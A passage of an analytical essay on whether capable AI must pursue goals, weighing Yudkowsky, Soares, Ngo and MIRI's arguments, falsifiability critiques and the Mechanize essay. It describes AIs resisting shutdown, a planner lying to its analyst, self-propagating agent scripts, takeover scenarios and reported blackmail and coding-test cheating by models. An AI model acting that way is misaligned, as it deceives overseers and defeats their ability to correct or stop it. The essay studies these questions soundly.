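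In the argument for the thesis, the system meets obstacles its training did not prepare it for. That step fails for protein folding. Making it a condition of the thesis is justified because a system that succeeds against unfamiliar obstacles does so by modelling the world and searching for actions. This is roughly what Lakatos wanted from someone who restricts a conjecture.

However, coping with the unfamiliar differs slightly from being good at many things. A system might perform well in a hundred fields because its builders had plenty of examples from each, like an Alice who has memorised the routes in a hundred towns. It would look general, but the argument about rulebooks would not apply to it. Yudkowsky and Soares seem aware of this, since they advise judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. So the derivation supports "general" in the sense of coping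 with the unfamiliar, and a defender who uses the word more loosely cannot rely on it.

The derivation is also consistent with narrow systems that do search, such as Stockfish. In a narrow domain, search is one of several methods, and the choice among them depends on the problem and on the system's builders.

The supplement also describes how the need for search grows. A thermostat can keep a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater indefinitely. Some digger wasps are almost as inflexible. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go in to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp learned after two or three rounds and took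 the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver can notice that its twigs were rotten and fetch a different kind.

They use animals to argue that planning is useful long before it reaches the human level. Brain tissue uses energy, so if extra flexibility brought no benefit until an animal was as clever as a human, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's. This supports the gradient form of the thesis. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay that reaches equally pessimistic conclusions, instead treats general intelligence as binary, "with nothing in-between". The argument from complicated reality fits the gradient better, because obstacles can be unfamiliar to any degree. A defender of a sudden step would need a further argument about training, for example that past a certain point one general method becomes easier to learn than many separate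 patterns.

### Red cars and blue cars

Even if a flexible search is useful, it might be possible to train an AI that searches only for solutions to the problems people give it. Yudkowsky argues against relying on this with an analogy about red and blue cars. An engineer who trains an AI to drive using only red cars will get one that can drive blue cars too, since steering, braking and watching the road are the same for both. The engineer might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but that would take a separate effort, and the AI would still be able to drive them.

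In the analogy, red cars are the tasks people want done, such as engineering or science, and blue cars are the ones they fear, such as outwitting the people in charge. The reason Yudkowsky gave Ngo is that difficult problems contain many subproblems, and training will probably first produce a single set of patterns that works for all of them. He pointed to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had argued against him that AI would need training in many separate domains, but GPT-3 generalised across domains even more than Yudkowsky had expected.

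He also gave the example of human evolution, in which the abilities that helped our ancestors chip flint handaxes and outmanoeuvre one another turned out to be enough to build nuclear power stations.

The strength of the analogy depends on whether the wanted and feared tasks are as similar as red and blue cars. Ngo said that people who don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities tend to lump those abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. To show that science and manipulation are more like red and blue cars than like sight and hearing, a defender of the analogy has to identify the machinery they share. Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining this part to anyone.

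Ngo also suggested that humans might be a misleading example because the human genome is too small to pass on what parents have learned. Every child has to work out the world afresh, which favours general learning. Neural networks have no such constraint. Yudkowsky thought the constraint had indisputably made humans more agentic. He expected that an AI without the same pressure, built carefully around memorised patterns, might take longer to generalise to taking over the world. So whether an AI generalises from useful tasks to feared ones depends partly on how people train it, not only on how complex the world is.

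Finding plans is also different from acting on them. Ngo imagined a planner that takes a description of a situation and a goal and outputs a plan, but pursues no goals of its own. Yudkowsky granted that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he said it would be "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind, because somebody could give it the real world as its situation and carry out the plan it produced.

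*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* presents this as a story about a language model with no wants and no memory between answers. A user asks for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model replies with a short script that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. A user who runs the script starts a growing tree of programs that coordinate and improve themselves, although the model was only giving a good answer. Everything after the script is imagined, and the disaster happens only if someone runs the script. But the story illustrates why Yudkowsky's allies pay so little attention to whether a system wants anything.

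Ngo's planner and the model in the story both complicate the thesis. The planner searches for actions whose predicted outcomes score well, so it satisfies the thesis as worded. But it does not keep pursuing an outcome when circumstances change, so it does not "want" that outcome in the behaviourist sense. Evidence that capable systems search in this way would therefore support the thesis without showing that they resist interference.

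### Soares and the nearly tautological link

Soares (2023) makes the most direct argument that wanting comes with capability, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. He was answering people who pointed out that language models had turned out not to want much, and asked when those who had expected "agents" would change their minds. AI at the time was poor at long-horizon tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that "these are more-or-less the same fact".

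Long projects run into unforeseen problems, and a system that switches targets at every setback will not finish them. A system that does finish must therefore keep returning to the same target. Soares calls that behaviour "wanting", regardless of what happens inside the system. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

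Soares says that the point seems "almost tautological" to him. If success and wanting both mean reaching a target despite obstacles, then one measurement yields both and they correlate by definition. That makes this part of the claim very hard to deny, but it also means there are hardly any potential falsifiers, Popper's term for possible observations that would contradict a claim.

Suppose an AI manages a warehouse's move to a new building. It solves nine out of ten problems, such as late lorries, lost keys and missing forms, so by Soares's definition it strongly wants the move to happen. Then the owner cancels the move. The AI might stop at once, or it might treat the cancellation as one more obstacle. People worry about AI because of the second possibility, but the AI's earlier record is compatible with both, and the definition gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

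Soares makes two further claims that are not tautologies. He argues that an AI will probably come to want different outcomes from those its builders trained it to reach, just as humans behaved for a long time as if they wanted to spread their genes and then invented birth control. He says he gives "even less argument" for this than for his original claim. He also argues that an AI good at overcoming obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Researchers can test both claims, and the danger depends on them much more than on the near-tautology.

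Some readers questioned Soares's definition of wanting. One objected that a chess program will do nothing to stop someone who flips over the board. Soares had already granted that chess programs want something in a sense, since they steer the game to checkmate however the opponent plays. But if that is enough, wanting something in one domain implies little about behaviour outside it. Another reader pointed out that a system good at finding the action that produces the most *X* may be just as good at finding the one that produces the most *Y*, in which case it has no fixed goal. A defender replied that a system that wants whatever its users ask it to want would be very safe and would still count as wanting something. On that reading the claim is still true, but it is much weaker than the warnings it is supposed to support.

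The near-tautology still helps catch inconsistent expectations. A later reviewer of Soares's post described an investor who complains that language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, and someone else who finds the same fact reassuring. The investor is paying people to change it, so the reassurance lasts only until they succeed. The reviewer nevertheless voted against including the post in a collection of the year's best writing, because it ignored the main reasons for hope. For instance, an AI might want both to finish its project and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority whenever the two conflict.

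The argument applies to real AI only if the jobs people will give it contain the right kind of obstacles, which is a factual question. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report on MIRI's website, argues that they do by looking at the work involved in new scientific research. The version on the forum LessWrong, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*, describes this work as equivalent to years of human labour, with problems that nobody can list in advance. It argues that the capabilities required for such work lead to goal-directed behaviour, and grants that the AI systems of 2024 did not yet show this behaviour.

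### Why the pivotal level matters

The defence of "pivotal" is that it picks out the systems worth arguing about. Ngo had proposed an AI that analyses experiments brilliantly for a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do with "the intelligence thus weakened", rather than objecting that such an AI was impossible. If people could save the world using a rock, he said, "I can build you a very safe rock".

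One reader of the published debate wished that Yudkowsky would stop talking about pivotal acts and explain why intelligence should imply an urge to act in the real world. Another replied briefly that a smart and general enough AI will model the physical world and chains of possible outcomes in it, and will be able to search for policies that make complicated outcomes much more or less likely. On this view, the idea of a pivotal act specifies which level of "sufficiently smart" matters in practice.

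This amounts to comparing two levels of capability. Call the level at which AI starts to pursue outcomes in the real world *g*, and the lowest level at which it can perform a pivotal act *p*. If *g* is well above *p*, people can build an AI at level *p*, use it to remove the danger, and mostly not worry about what happens at *g*. If *g* is at or below *p*, any AI strong enough to help already pursues outcomes. A safe AI below *p* would therefore not change Yudkowsky's view of humanity's prospects.

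The first reader was not satisfied, because an AI could do all three things on the list without tending to carry out its plans. He feared an AI that also plans to get its plans adopted, for example by lying to the analyst who reads them.

For the comparison to be bad news, a defender has to show that *g* is not above *p*. Yudkowsky argues that pivotal work resembles active science. An AI that only studies observations it had no part in producing, such as a file of results from a particle collider, does not need an important part of scientific thinking. He thought such an AI might be less dangerous than an active scientist, but he knew of no pivotal act that requires only the ability to study existing observations. Active science requires experiments, and designing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses. This is a search over *S(R(a))*,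 where the score depends on how much the AI would learn from the result.

Yudkowsky has also argued that nobody can train an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, because each would cost too much, or on a thousand failed attempts to destroy the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to succeed at something far from its training, where memorised patterns are supposed to fail. If so, the argument for "general" also covers pivotal systems, and the two limits have a common source. But the level *p* depends on politics as well as engineering. Ngo thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they viewed geopolitics differently, and if a treaty or a frightening demonstration could stop dangerous projects, *p* would be lower.

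### How defenders worded the claim in 2025 and 2026

Defenders have since put the claim in several ways. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that building AIs that can do "sufficiently impressive things" will "tend to cause the AIs ...". In the book itself, they discuss whether more advanced AIs *must* want things. *The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, cautiously states in a heading that superintelligent AI is "very likely" to show goal-oriented behaviour. It then makes a bolder claim as the deeper reason, that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour.

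The strongest wording of this view comes from a 2026 argument on LessWrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had criticised pessimists for treating a vague argument about incentives as proof. He thought they assumed that AI models pursue a single goal in a clean, consequentialist manner, whereas his researchers had found the models to be psychologically much more complex. A defender of the pessimists replied by appealing to instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Instrumental Convergence* as the idea that certain dangerous strategies are useful for the vast majority of possible goals. If tendencies towards such strategies don't emerge in some form, the defender wrote, the AI "won't actually be sufficiently powerful for what you want to do".

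Another reader replied that this seems false of ordinary programming agents. A capable one might recognise that taking over the world would, in theory, improve its chances of finishing a program. But if training has taught it to respond to such requests by thinking about code, it will just write the code. The reader anticipated the objection that a programming agent isn't general, and he pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude works as a programmer when people ask it for code and as a generalist when they ask for something else.

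He called this *shaped cognition* and contrasted it with reasoning from consequences. Humans use both. Nobody could have reached the Moon without planning for outcomes. But experts in established fields often just see the right move, while novices make mistakes by trying to reason it out. The defender considered such cases uninteresting and recommended looking at fierce, open-ended competition instead. Even if someone builds a powerful AI that doesn't seek power, he argued, someone else could probably build a stronger one that does. He added that there might be ways to build AI without consequentialism, and that present training methods might not produce it for some time, but that this "wouldn't change my position".

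That last concession makes his argument harder to refute but less informative. He now mainly claims that consequentialism is a very powerful way to get things done, which could be true even if no AI that people use works that way. His worry about a stronger rival also concerns competition between builders, not what a capable system must be like.

The wordings differ both in the condition they place on the system and in how strongly they connect it to goal-pursuit.

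| Who and when | Condition on the system | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Learns a sufficiently superhuman skill, using outgrowths of modern methods | "Extremely liable" to generalise to taking over the world |
| Soares, 2023 | Succeeds at long-horizon tasks | "More-or-less the same fact" as wanting |
| MIRI, 2025 | Is superintelligent | Goal-oriented behaviour is "very likely" |
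| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Does "sufficiently impressive things" | Will "tend to" want things |
| Defender on LessWrong, 2026 | Is powerful enough for what people want | Has convergent tendencies in some form |

None of these conditions is literally "general" or "pivotal". Length of task comes closest to what the derivation supports, since long tasks usually bring unfamiliar obstacles. The derivation gives less support to "sufficiently impressive". Predicting protein structures is very impressive, so "sufficiently" has to be defined in a way that excludes AlphaFold 2, and the argument about rulebooks doesn't help with that.

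### Which steps give "must"

Parts of the derivation do establish a necessity. If the same outcome calls for different actions in different circumstances, a system that reliably reaches it must respond to its circumstances, though even a thermostat does this. A complete rulebook for the open world is also impossible. A computer could store the trillion rules for the invented lorry journey, but with a hundred possible events a day instead of four, there would be 10⁴⁰ rules, far more than any machine could hold. A system that copes with that much variety must choose its actions in some more compact way.

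Search is one way to respond sensibly to inputs that nobody listed, but a trained network of overlapping patterns can also do this, so it isn't a rulebook in Yudkowsky's sense. He and Soares claim only that memorised policies generalise "much more slowly" than a model of the world combined with planning. That makes search more likely the further a task lies from the training examples, but it doesn't establish a distance at which search becomes unavoidable. The red-car argument is also probabilistic, because it concerns which solution training tends to find first.

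Yudkowsky's argument about waste does support a "must", but only for an ideal agent. Someone who pays five apples for an item, trades it for two oranges and trades those for four apples has lost an apple for nothing. Training that penalises such losses pushes a system towards consistency. Coherence theorems imply that, under their assumptions, an agent whose choices are fully consistent acts as if it were maximising a single score. Real systems fall short of this ideal, and Yudkowsky described them as imperfect shadows of it. The theorems don't settle how close to the ideal an AI must be to do useful science, or whether its score would depend on the state of the world or on something else, such as how the AI behaves along the way.

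An argument made of several probable steps can also have a fairly doubtful conclusion. Suppose that hard tasks probably require search, that training probably finds a general search first, and that such a search probably comes with persistent goals. If each step has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is about 0.73. If each has a probability of 0.7, that falls to about 0.34. These numbers are invented, but the strength of the conclusion depends heavily on whether "by default" means nearly always or just more often than not.

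Yudkowsky answered this kind of worry by saying that people judge his idea by the wrong standard. He compared it to probability theory, which nobody tests the way astronomers tested Newton's theory of gravity. The right question, he wrote, is how anyone knows that a real thing "ends up looking like it's close to the abstraction". For AI, that means finding out how closely trained systems resemble an ideal planner, which no one can learn from the derivation alone.

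## The view that the limits protect the thesis from refutation

Critics of the derivation doubt that anyone could discover it was wrong. Defenders can say that any system that doesn't pursue outcomes is not yet general or powerful enough. Confirmation would come from a powerful enough system that does pursue them, and by then it may be too late to help anybody. Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on this in 2021, and others have since made the point more bluntly.

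### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

On 14 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky regards as the more technical form of his idea of consequentialism. It covers cases where an action could have several results. The agent multiplies the score of each possible result *r* by its probability, adds these up, and picks the action *a* with the highest total:

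Σ *P(r | a)* × *S(r)*.

Suppose a driver thinks a mountain road has a 0.7 chance of being open, and values getting through at 10 and turning back at 0. The mountain road is then worth 7, so the driver should prefer it to a longer road that is certain to be open and worth 6.

Ngo asked whether the theory had any predictive successes, for example in economics. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because creatures that evolution had trained to run around the savanna also went to the Moon. Ngo said he wanted correct predictions that people had made using the theory.

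Yudkowsky replied that the theory had made few novel predictions because people had usually reached the same predictions earlier by shallower reasoning. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. No other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, he said, and organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead, but a sceptic will call it common sense because everyone already knew that people enjoy sex. Similarly, he argued, humans would not choose actions by their predicted outcomes if strong selection for outcomes did not produce minds that do so.

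Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory, but he pointed out that people have also used the theory of evolution to make novel predictions. He said it would be very strange if a theory with such strong claims about things nobody can verify yet could not shed light on anything people can verify now. Yudkowsky answered that his theory makes the same kind of claim about both. For example, if a regulation stops somebody from making money, the theory predicts that the person will look for a way around the regulation. Ngo objected that any theory can be made to fit what is already known. Yudkowsky replied that this is true only when someone derives the theory's predictions incorrectly. Ngo thought the dispute was about whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly.

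Yudkowsky then said that "we have only two major datapoints" about general optimisation processes, natural selection and humans. He argued that people who decline to reason from those two will rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought the shortage of data made the lack of successful predictions a bigger problem. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory that had made detailed advance predictions and had them confirmed by experiment, but suggested that this was an unrealistic wish. He compared working without such a theory to being lost in a forest, working out which way is north and walking that way, with less confidence than a person with a map.

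The regulation example is the best of these answers because it concerns what an agent does when something blocks its way. But it is about people, and Yudkowsky had people in mind when he formed the theory, so it adds little support by Worrall's standard of use-novelty. The two data points are also less alike than the argument requires. Arbital classes natural selection as a pseudoconsequentialist because it makes no forecasts. On the strict definition, one of the two known general optimisers therefore produced eyes and wings without being a consequentialist. A defender can answer that natural selection took billions of years, and that an AI with a few weeks to solve a new problem can't work that way.

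Yudkowsky's confidence is also hard to reconcile with the forest. When Ngo asked him how likely a "miracle", as Yudkowsky called it, was to save humanity, Yudkowsky put the chance below 10 per cent, although he said this was largely because people were so unprepared to take advantage of one.

Yudkowsky did offer one real advance prediction. He said that a large neural network trained until it "starts solving lots of novel problems" will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and to divide limited resources between its plans by roughly multiplying the two. Ngo replied that he had asked for successful predictions, and in 2021 nobody could say whether this was one. But Yudkowsky included the condition about novel problems when he made the prediction.

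### Reinforcement learning and bacteria

Ngo's example of a novel prediction from an abstract theory was the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent measurements will usually follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed too easy to him.

A reader of the published transcript was happy to make that claim for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Much of the field rests on the Bellman equation. In a simple form, it defines the value *V* of a situation *s* as

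*V(s)* = max over *a* of [*reward(s, a)* + expected *V*(next situation)].

A program can start with random values and adjust them until they satisfy the equation, at which point it behaves optimally. DeepMind used this method to master Atari video games. Its success shows that maximizing expected utility is an excellent way to build agents. But the engineers put the equation into the program, so its presence there is no evidence of what a network would learn if they hadn't.

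Another reader made a prediction about bacteria, which nobody designed. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A. Doing both at once would waste energy, so the bacterium should suppress one reaction. Utility theory generalises this to any number of reactions. At any time, one should be able to assign every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses each reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

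A cycle of three reactions illustrates what this rules out. Suppose a cell turns A into B, B into C and C back into A, and each step burns energy worth *e*. If all three reactions run, the values must satisfy

*v(A)* + *e* ≤ *v(B)*, *v(B)* + *e* ≤ *v(C)* and *v(C)* + *e* ≤ *v(A)*.

Adding these gives 3*e* ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy is worth anything to the cell. So the theory predicts that biologists will not find all three running together.

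The reader offered this as an advance prediction, without having seen any data on it. But he added that if it failed, biologists would probably have discovered a previously unknown purpose for the wasted energy. A critic complained that this sounded as if the prediction's failure would not count against the theory. The reader replied that the fallback was also falsifiable. If biologists investigated the anomaly and found no hidden purpose, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

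The critic accepted this answer, which is good but incomplete. Adams and Le Verrier used the same kind of fallback when they proposed an unseen planet. But it is harder to say when to stop looking for a purpose in a cell than when to stop looking for a planet. The reader mentioned that cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or respond quickly, and a determined biologist can nearly always suggest another purpose.

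Even if the prediction were fully confirmed, it would be little evidence about AI. It would show that natural selection removes waste from metabolism, which doesn't require a bacterium to forecast anything. The prediction tests whether expected utility describes well-adapted organisms, but the consequentialism thesis is about how capable minds work.

### Not even wrong

Ngo later explained that he worried less that the theory was false than that it was too vague to be false. He thought most attempts to unify very different phenomena are "not even wrong". Expected utility is well defined in limited artificial settings, but he suspected that outside them people were relying on intuitions about how the mathematics carries over.

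Ngo gave the deliberately exaggerated example of someone who applies fluid dynamics to the economy on the grounds that money flows and markets can be turbulent. Ngo would have trouble telling this person exactly where the theory goes wrong, because its claims are too vague. His more realistic example was cultural evolution. Cultures do change in ways that resemble natural selection, but he wouldn't trust the resemblance in a world where AIs shape the culture.

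Ngo compared asking for advance predictions to asking someone to bet, since both help separate a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that people should ask how close a real thing comes to the abstraction. Ngo replied that they first need to know whether the abstraction makes sense, and that he couldn't check this because it was in Yudkowsky's head.

Several readers defended Yudkowsky by comparing his theory to thermodynamics. If an inventor presents a heat engine that seems more efficient than thermodynamics allows, a physicist looks for a hidden source of energy before doubting the theory. One reader argued that someone who understands why the laws of thermodynamics follow from deeper physics is right not to be swayed by general complaints about missing predictions. On this view, critics should instead identify a relevant difference between the theory and AI and show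 that it undermines the conclusion.

Ngo thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. By the same rule, people would have to believe in a deep theory linking AI to capitalism, and another linking intelligence to ethics, until somebody refuted each in detail. He agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but asked what outsiders should believe if they don't have time to learn them.

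Ngo's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Physicists trust thermodynamics partly because of its connection to deeper laws, but outsiders trust it because engineers have used it to build engines for two centuries. Yudkowsky said that there would be no debate if this were a matter of thermodynamics. But a defender can fix the vagueness. The formula *S(R(a))*, with *R* as a real forecast, is already much more definite than saying that money flows.

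### Endpoints and what comes before them

In May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that called for shutting down the development of the most advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected in a comment. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to think AI would more likely than not kill everyone this century without a global pause. He guessed that they put the risk above 80 per cent, while he put it below 20 per cent. He complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. He argued that a model of the world strong enough to justify such confidence about the end should almost certainly also yield predictions about the years before it.

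Yudkowsky has answered complaints like this by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps towards them. Barnett called that a cop-out, but other readers defended it with examples. Everyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute is almost certain to decay within an hour, though nobody knows exactly when.

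The examples are correct, but they don't show that a well-supported theory can do without earlier predictions. The chance that the atom survives the hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists can be that sure it will decay because the same law implies that out of 1,000 such atoms, about 500 will remain after one minute and 250 after two, which they can check by counting. Similarly, people expect Stockfish to win because it has already beaten so many strong players.

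A critic of MIRI made a similar point using the example of an asteroid. Astronomers who expect an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but they can say where in the sky it should appear beforehand. He distinguished arbitrary predictions about the intervening years, which nobody should demand, from those specific to the theory. For the consequentialism thesis, a prediction of the date of the next breakthrough would be arbitrary, while a prediction of how persistently the next model pursues a target despite obstacles would be specific to the theory.

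### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found it frustrating that people called MIRI's position unfalsifiable. In his account, MIRI had said that artificial general intelligence was coming and would kill everyone, and everybody else had denied both claims. As evidence accumulated, the others conceded that it was coming, then dismissed the claim that it would kill everyone as unfalsifiable. He argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, and that calling one of them unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that both make the same predictions, so the other is equally unfalsifiable.

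Another defender made the same argument using the cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will spread and kill the dog has made many risky predictions compared with people who expect the fire to go out. But if the other people agree that the fire will spread and think the dog will be fine, neither side has yet made a risky prediction relative to the other. The defender counted as a success the prediction that advanced AI would be agent-like, which many people had denied.

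Another reader answered Kokotajlo by comparing two theories, one that Jesus will come again and one that he will not. If Jesus returned tomorrow, the second theory would be refuted, but a day without his return would not refute the first. Kokotajlo replied that each uneventful day is slight evidence against the first theory, and that this evidence adds up over enough days.

Two toy theories help to settle this. *Resist* is the theory that, at some level of capability, general AIs will start to resist being switched off. *Never* is the theory that no AI ever will. Each starts with a probability of 0.5, and laboratories test ten successive generations of AI. The test results support different conclusions depending on what the believer in *Resist* says beforehand.

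| What the believer says beforehand | If all ten generations are quiet | If the fourth generation resists |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation has a 10 per cent chance of being the first to resist | *Resist* falls to 0.26 | *Never* is refuted and *Resist* gains |
| None will resist before the eleventh | *Resist* stays at 0.5 | Both theories are refuted |
| Nothing definite | The believer says it is too early to tell | The believer claims a success |

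In the first row, each quiet generation multiplies the odds of *Resist* by 0.9, so ten of them reduce even odds to 0.35 to 1. Kokotajlo is therefore right that evidence can count against a theory that no single observation refutes. The other reader is also right, because one act of resistance would refute *Never*, while no number of quiet generations could refute *Resist*. In the second row, the two theories fit all ten tests equally well as long as the AIs stay quiet, and Kokotajlo's symmetry holds completely.

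Critics of MIRI should object to the third row, where the believer treats resistance as in the first row and quiet as in the second. Probability theory doesn't allow this, because if seeing resistance would raise the probability of *Resist*, then failing to see it must lower that probability at least slightly. Another critic used the same rule to argue that if MIRI's researchers became more confident because of what they observed, then different observations should have made them less confident.

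The reader who disagreed with Kokotajlo also went through MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and extracted its implied predictions, including that an AI can make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He thought they had aged very well. But a claim that an AI *can* do something is like *Resist* in that one success establishes it, but if the AIs of 2025 had had no charisma, a believer could have kept waiting.

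With either qualifier, "general" or "pivotal", the restricted thesis can fall in any of the three rows. It falls in one of the first two if its defender names a level of generality in advance or gives even rough odds for each new generation of models. If the defender does neither, it falls in the third.

### The Mechanize essay and its critics

The fullest published version of the complaint is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The three founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, so they have a financial interest in the answer. But Barnett made the central complaint before the company existed.

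Responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they call a theory about how AIs learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they note that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never appeared in its training, and that in November 2025 people rarely if ever caught an AI plotting to kill everyone.

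Yudkowsky and Soares hold that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a chatbot's motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that this reasoning would make anyone's behaviour worthless as evidence. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without a specific reason. The comparison is persuasive because people have long experience with colleagues and know that very few are poisoners. They have no such experience with minds more capable than humans, so the underlying disagreement is about what to assume before seeing any evidence.

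In a paragraph-by-paragraph reply, S.K. argued that no existing model could survive without humans or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. It does follow from the thesis that such a model wouldn't try, since a planner that compares outcomes has no reason to attempt a plan it expects to fail. But then the absence of takeover plots can't count for or against the thesis, which puts the defender in the second row of the table.

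Yudkowsky and Soares also cite milder misbehaviour as support, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". A defender can consistently expect a weak AI to cheat but not attempt a takeover, because cheating might work. In that case, a run of capable models that didn't cheat should count against the theory.

Barnett and colleagues say that all this behaviour is distinctly human, and so supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of "alien drives". S.K. disagreed, pointing to GPT-4o's fixation on spirals and to "MechaHitler", which a badly worded instruction from its developer's staff was enough to produce. Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, went further, saying that MIRI's core predictions about present systems, such as deception, hacking and a reliance on brittle proxies, were coming true.

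Both sides treat the theory of alien drives as testable here. If the observations fit human drives better, as the essay argues, the theory has failed a test, which an unfalsifiable theory could not do. This part of the dispute is also about what AIs want, and a system with thoroughly human drives could still search for actions based on their outcomes, as humans do. Most of the essay's evidence therefore bears only indirectly on the consequentialism thesis.

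### Three charges that need separate answers

The restricted thesis is falsifiable in the sense that some possible observations would count against it. An AI scientist that was expert in every field and pursued no outcome, for example, would count heavily against it. A defender could insist that the machine was hiding its aims, but would then have to expect researchers who examine its workings to find some sign of them. Ngo's worry about vagueness is a more serious form of the charge that the thesis is unfalsifiable, because people who can't agree on what "general" means won't agree on whether a system is a counterexample.

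A second charge is that nobody can test the thesis until it is too late, though it may still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers have to align an AI before it is strong enough to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work on the first try once it is. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide between before and after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a tool but can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range where people can observe problems and correct them. S.K. replied with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AI step by step and fails to notice the misalignment because its researchers can't read the AI's reasoning. The scenario is fiction, but it describes a way gradual progress could go wrong.

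This charge is strong against the step form of the thesis but weak against the gradient form, which implies that persistence should increase over the same middle range that Barnett and colleagues describe. Someone who holds the step form may still be right, but has to get nearly all of their confidence from the derivation.

The remaining charge is that defenders' views have been tested, but defenders have never counted any result as a failure. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated language models nor predicted that AIs this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet have consistently described their theories as compatible with the new evidence. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has similarly accused Yudkowsky of shifting the standard.

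An episode from the 2021 debate gives this charge some support. Yudkowsky had long stressed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more intelligent. Companies then made rapid progress without it by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his arguments had not been false about their subject, and that other things were also true and happened first. Ngo replied that the forecast had depended on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make the idea less relevant. With that premise included, the argument is incorrect, rather than correct but about the wrong subject. Yudkowsky said "Sure" and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud.

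Yudkowsky did not entirely refuse to count the episode as a failure, since he called it a foreseeable mistake of his and said that the deep learning revolution had changed his views a great deal. But he saved the argument by narrowing its scope, just as "general" narrows the consequentialism thesis.

Agreeing on bets in advance would make such narrowing harder. One critic complained that his attempt to agree on a bet with Soares had failed, and that Christiano's attempt with Yudkowsky had produced little more than a bet on when AI would meet a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, objected to this complaint. A bet about olympiad problems would test how fast AI improves, but the result wouldn't show whether the winning system was pursuing a goal.

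## The view that the limits are real but the danger threshold lies higher

Some researchers accept that very capable AI will probably pursue outcomes, but think this begins, or becomes dangerous, at a higher level of capability than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In *Shah and Yudkowsky*, another transcript from the 2021 debates, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah says he is in "violent agreement" that plans with a very large impact need consequentialist reasoning. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thought many precautions raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, even if they don't solve it. For example, if an AI only writes plans, a plan can cause extinction only if the people carrying it out fail to notice where it leads.

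As defined earlier, *g* is the level at which AI starts to pursue outcomes in the real world, and *p* is the lowest level at which it can perform a pivotal act. People who hold this third view would put *g*, or the level at which pursuing those outcomes becomes deadly, higher than Yudkowsky does and perhaps above *p*.

### Understanding before power

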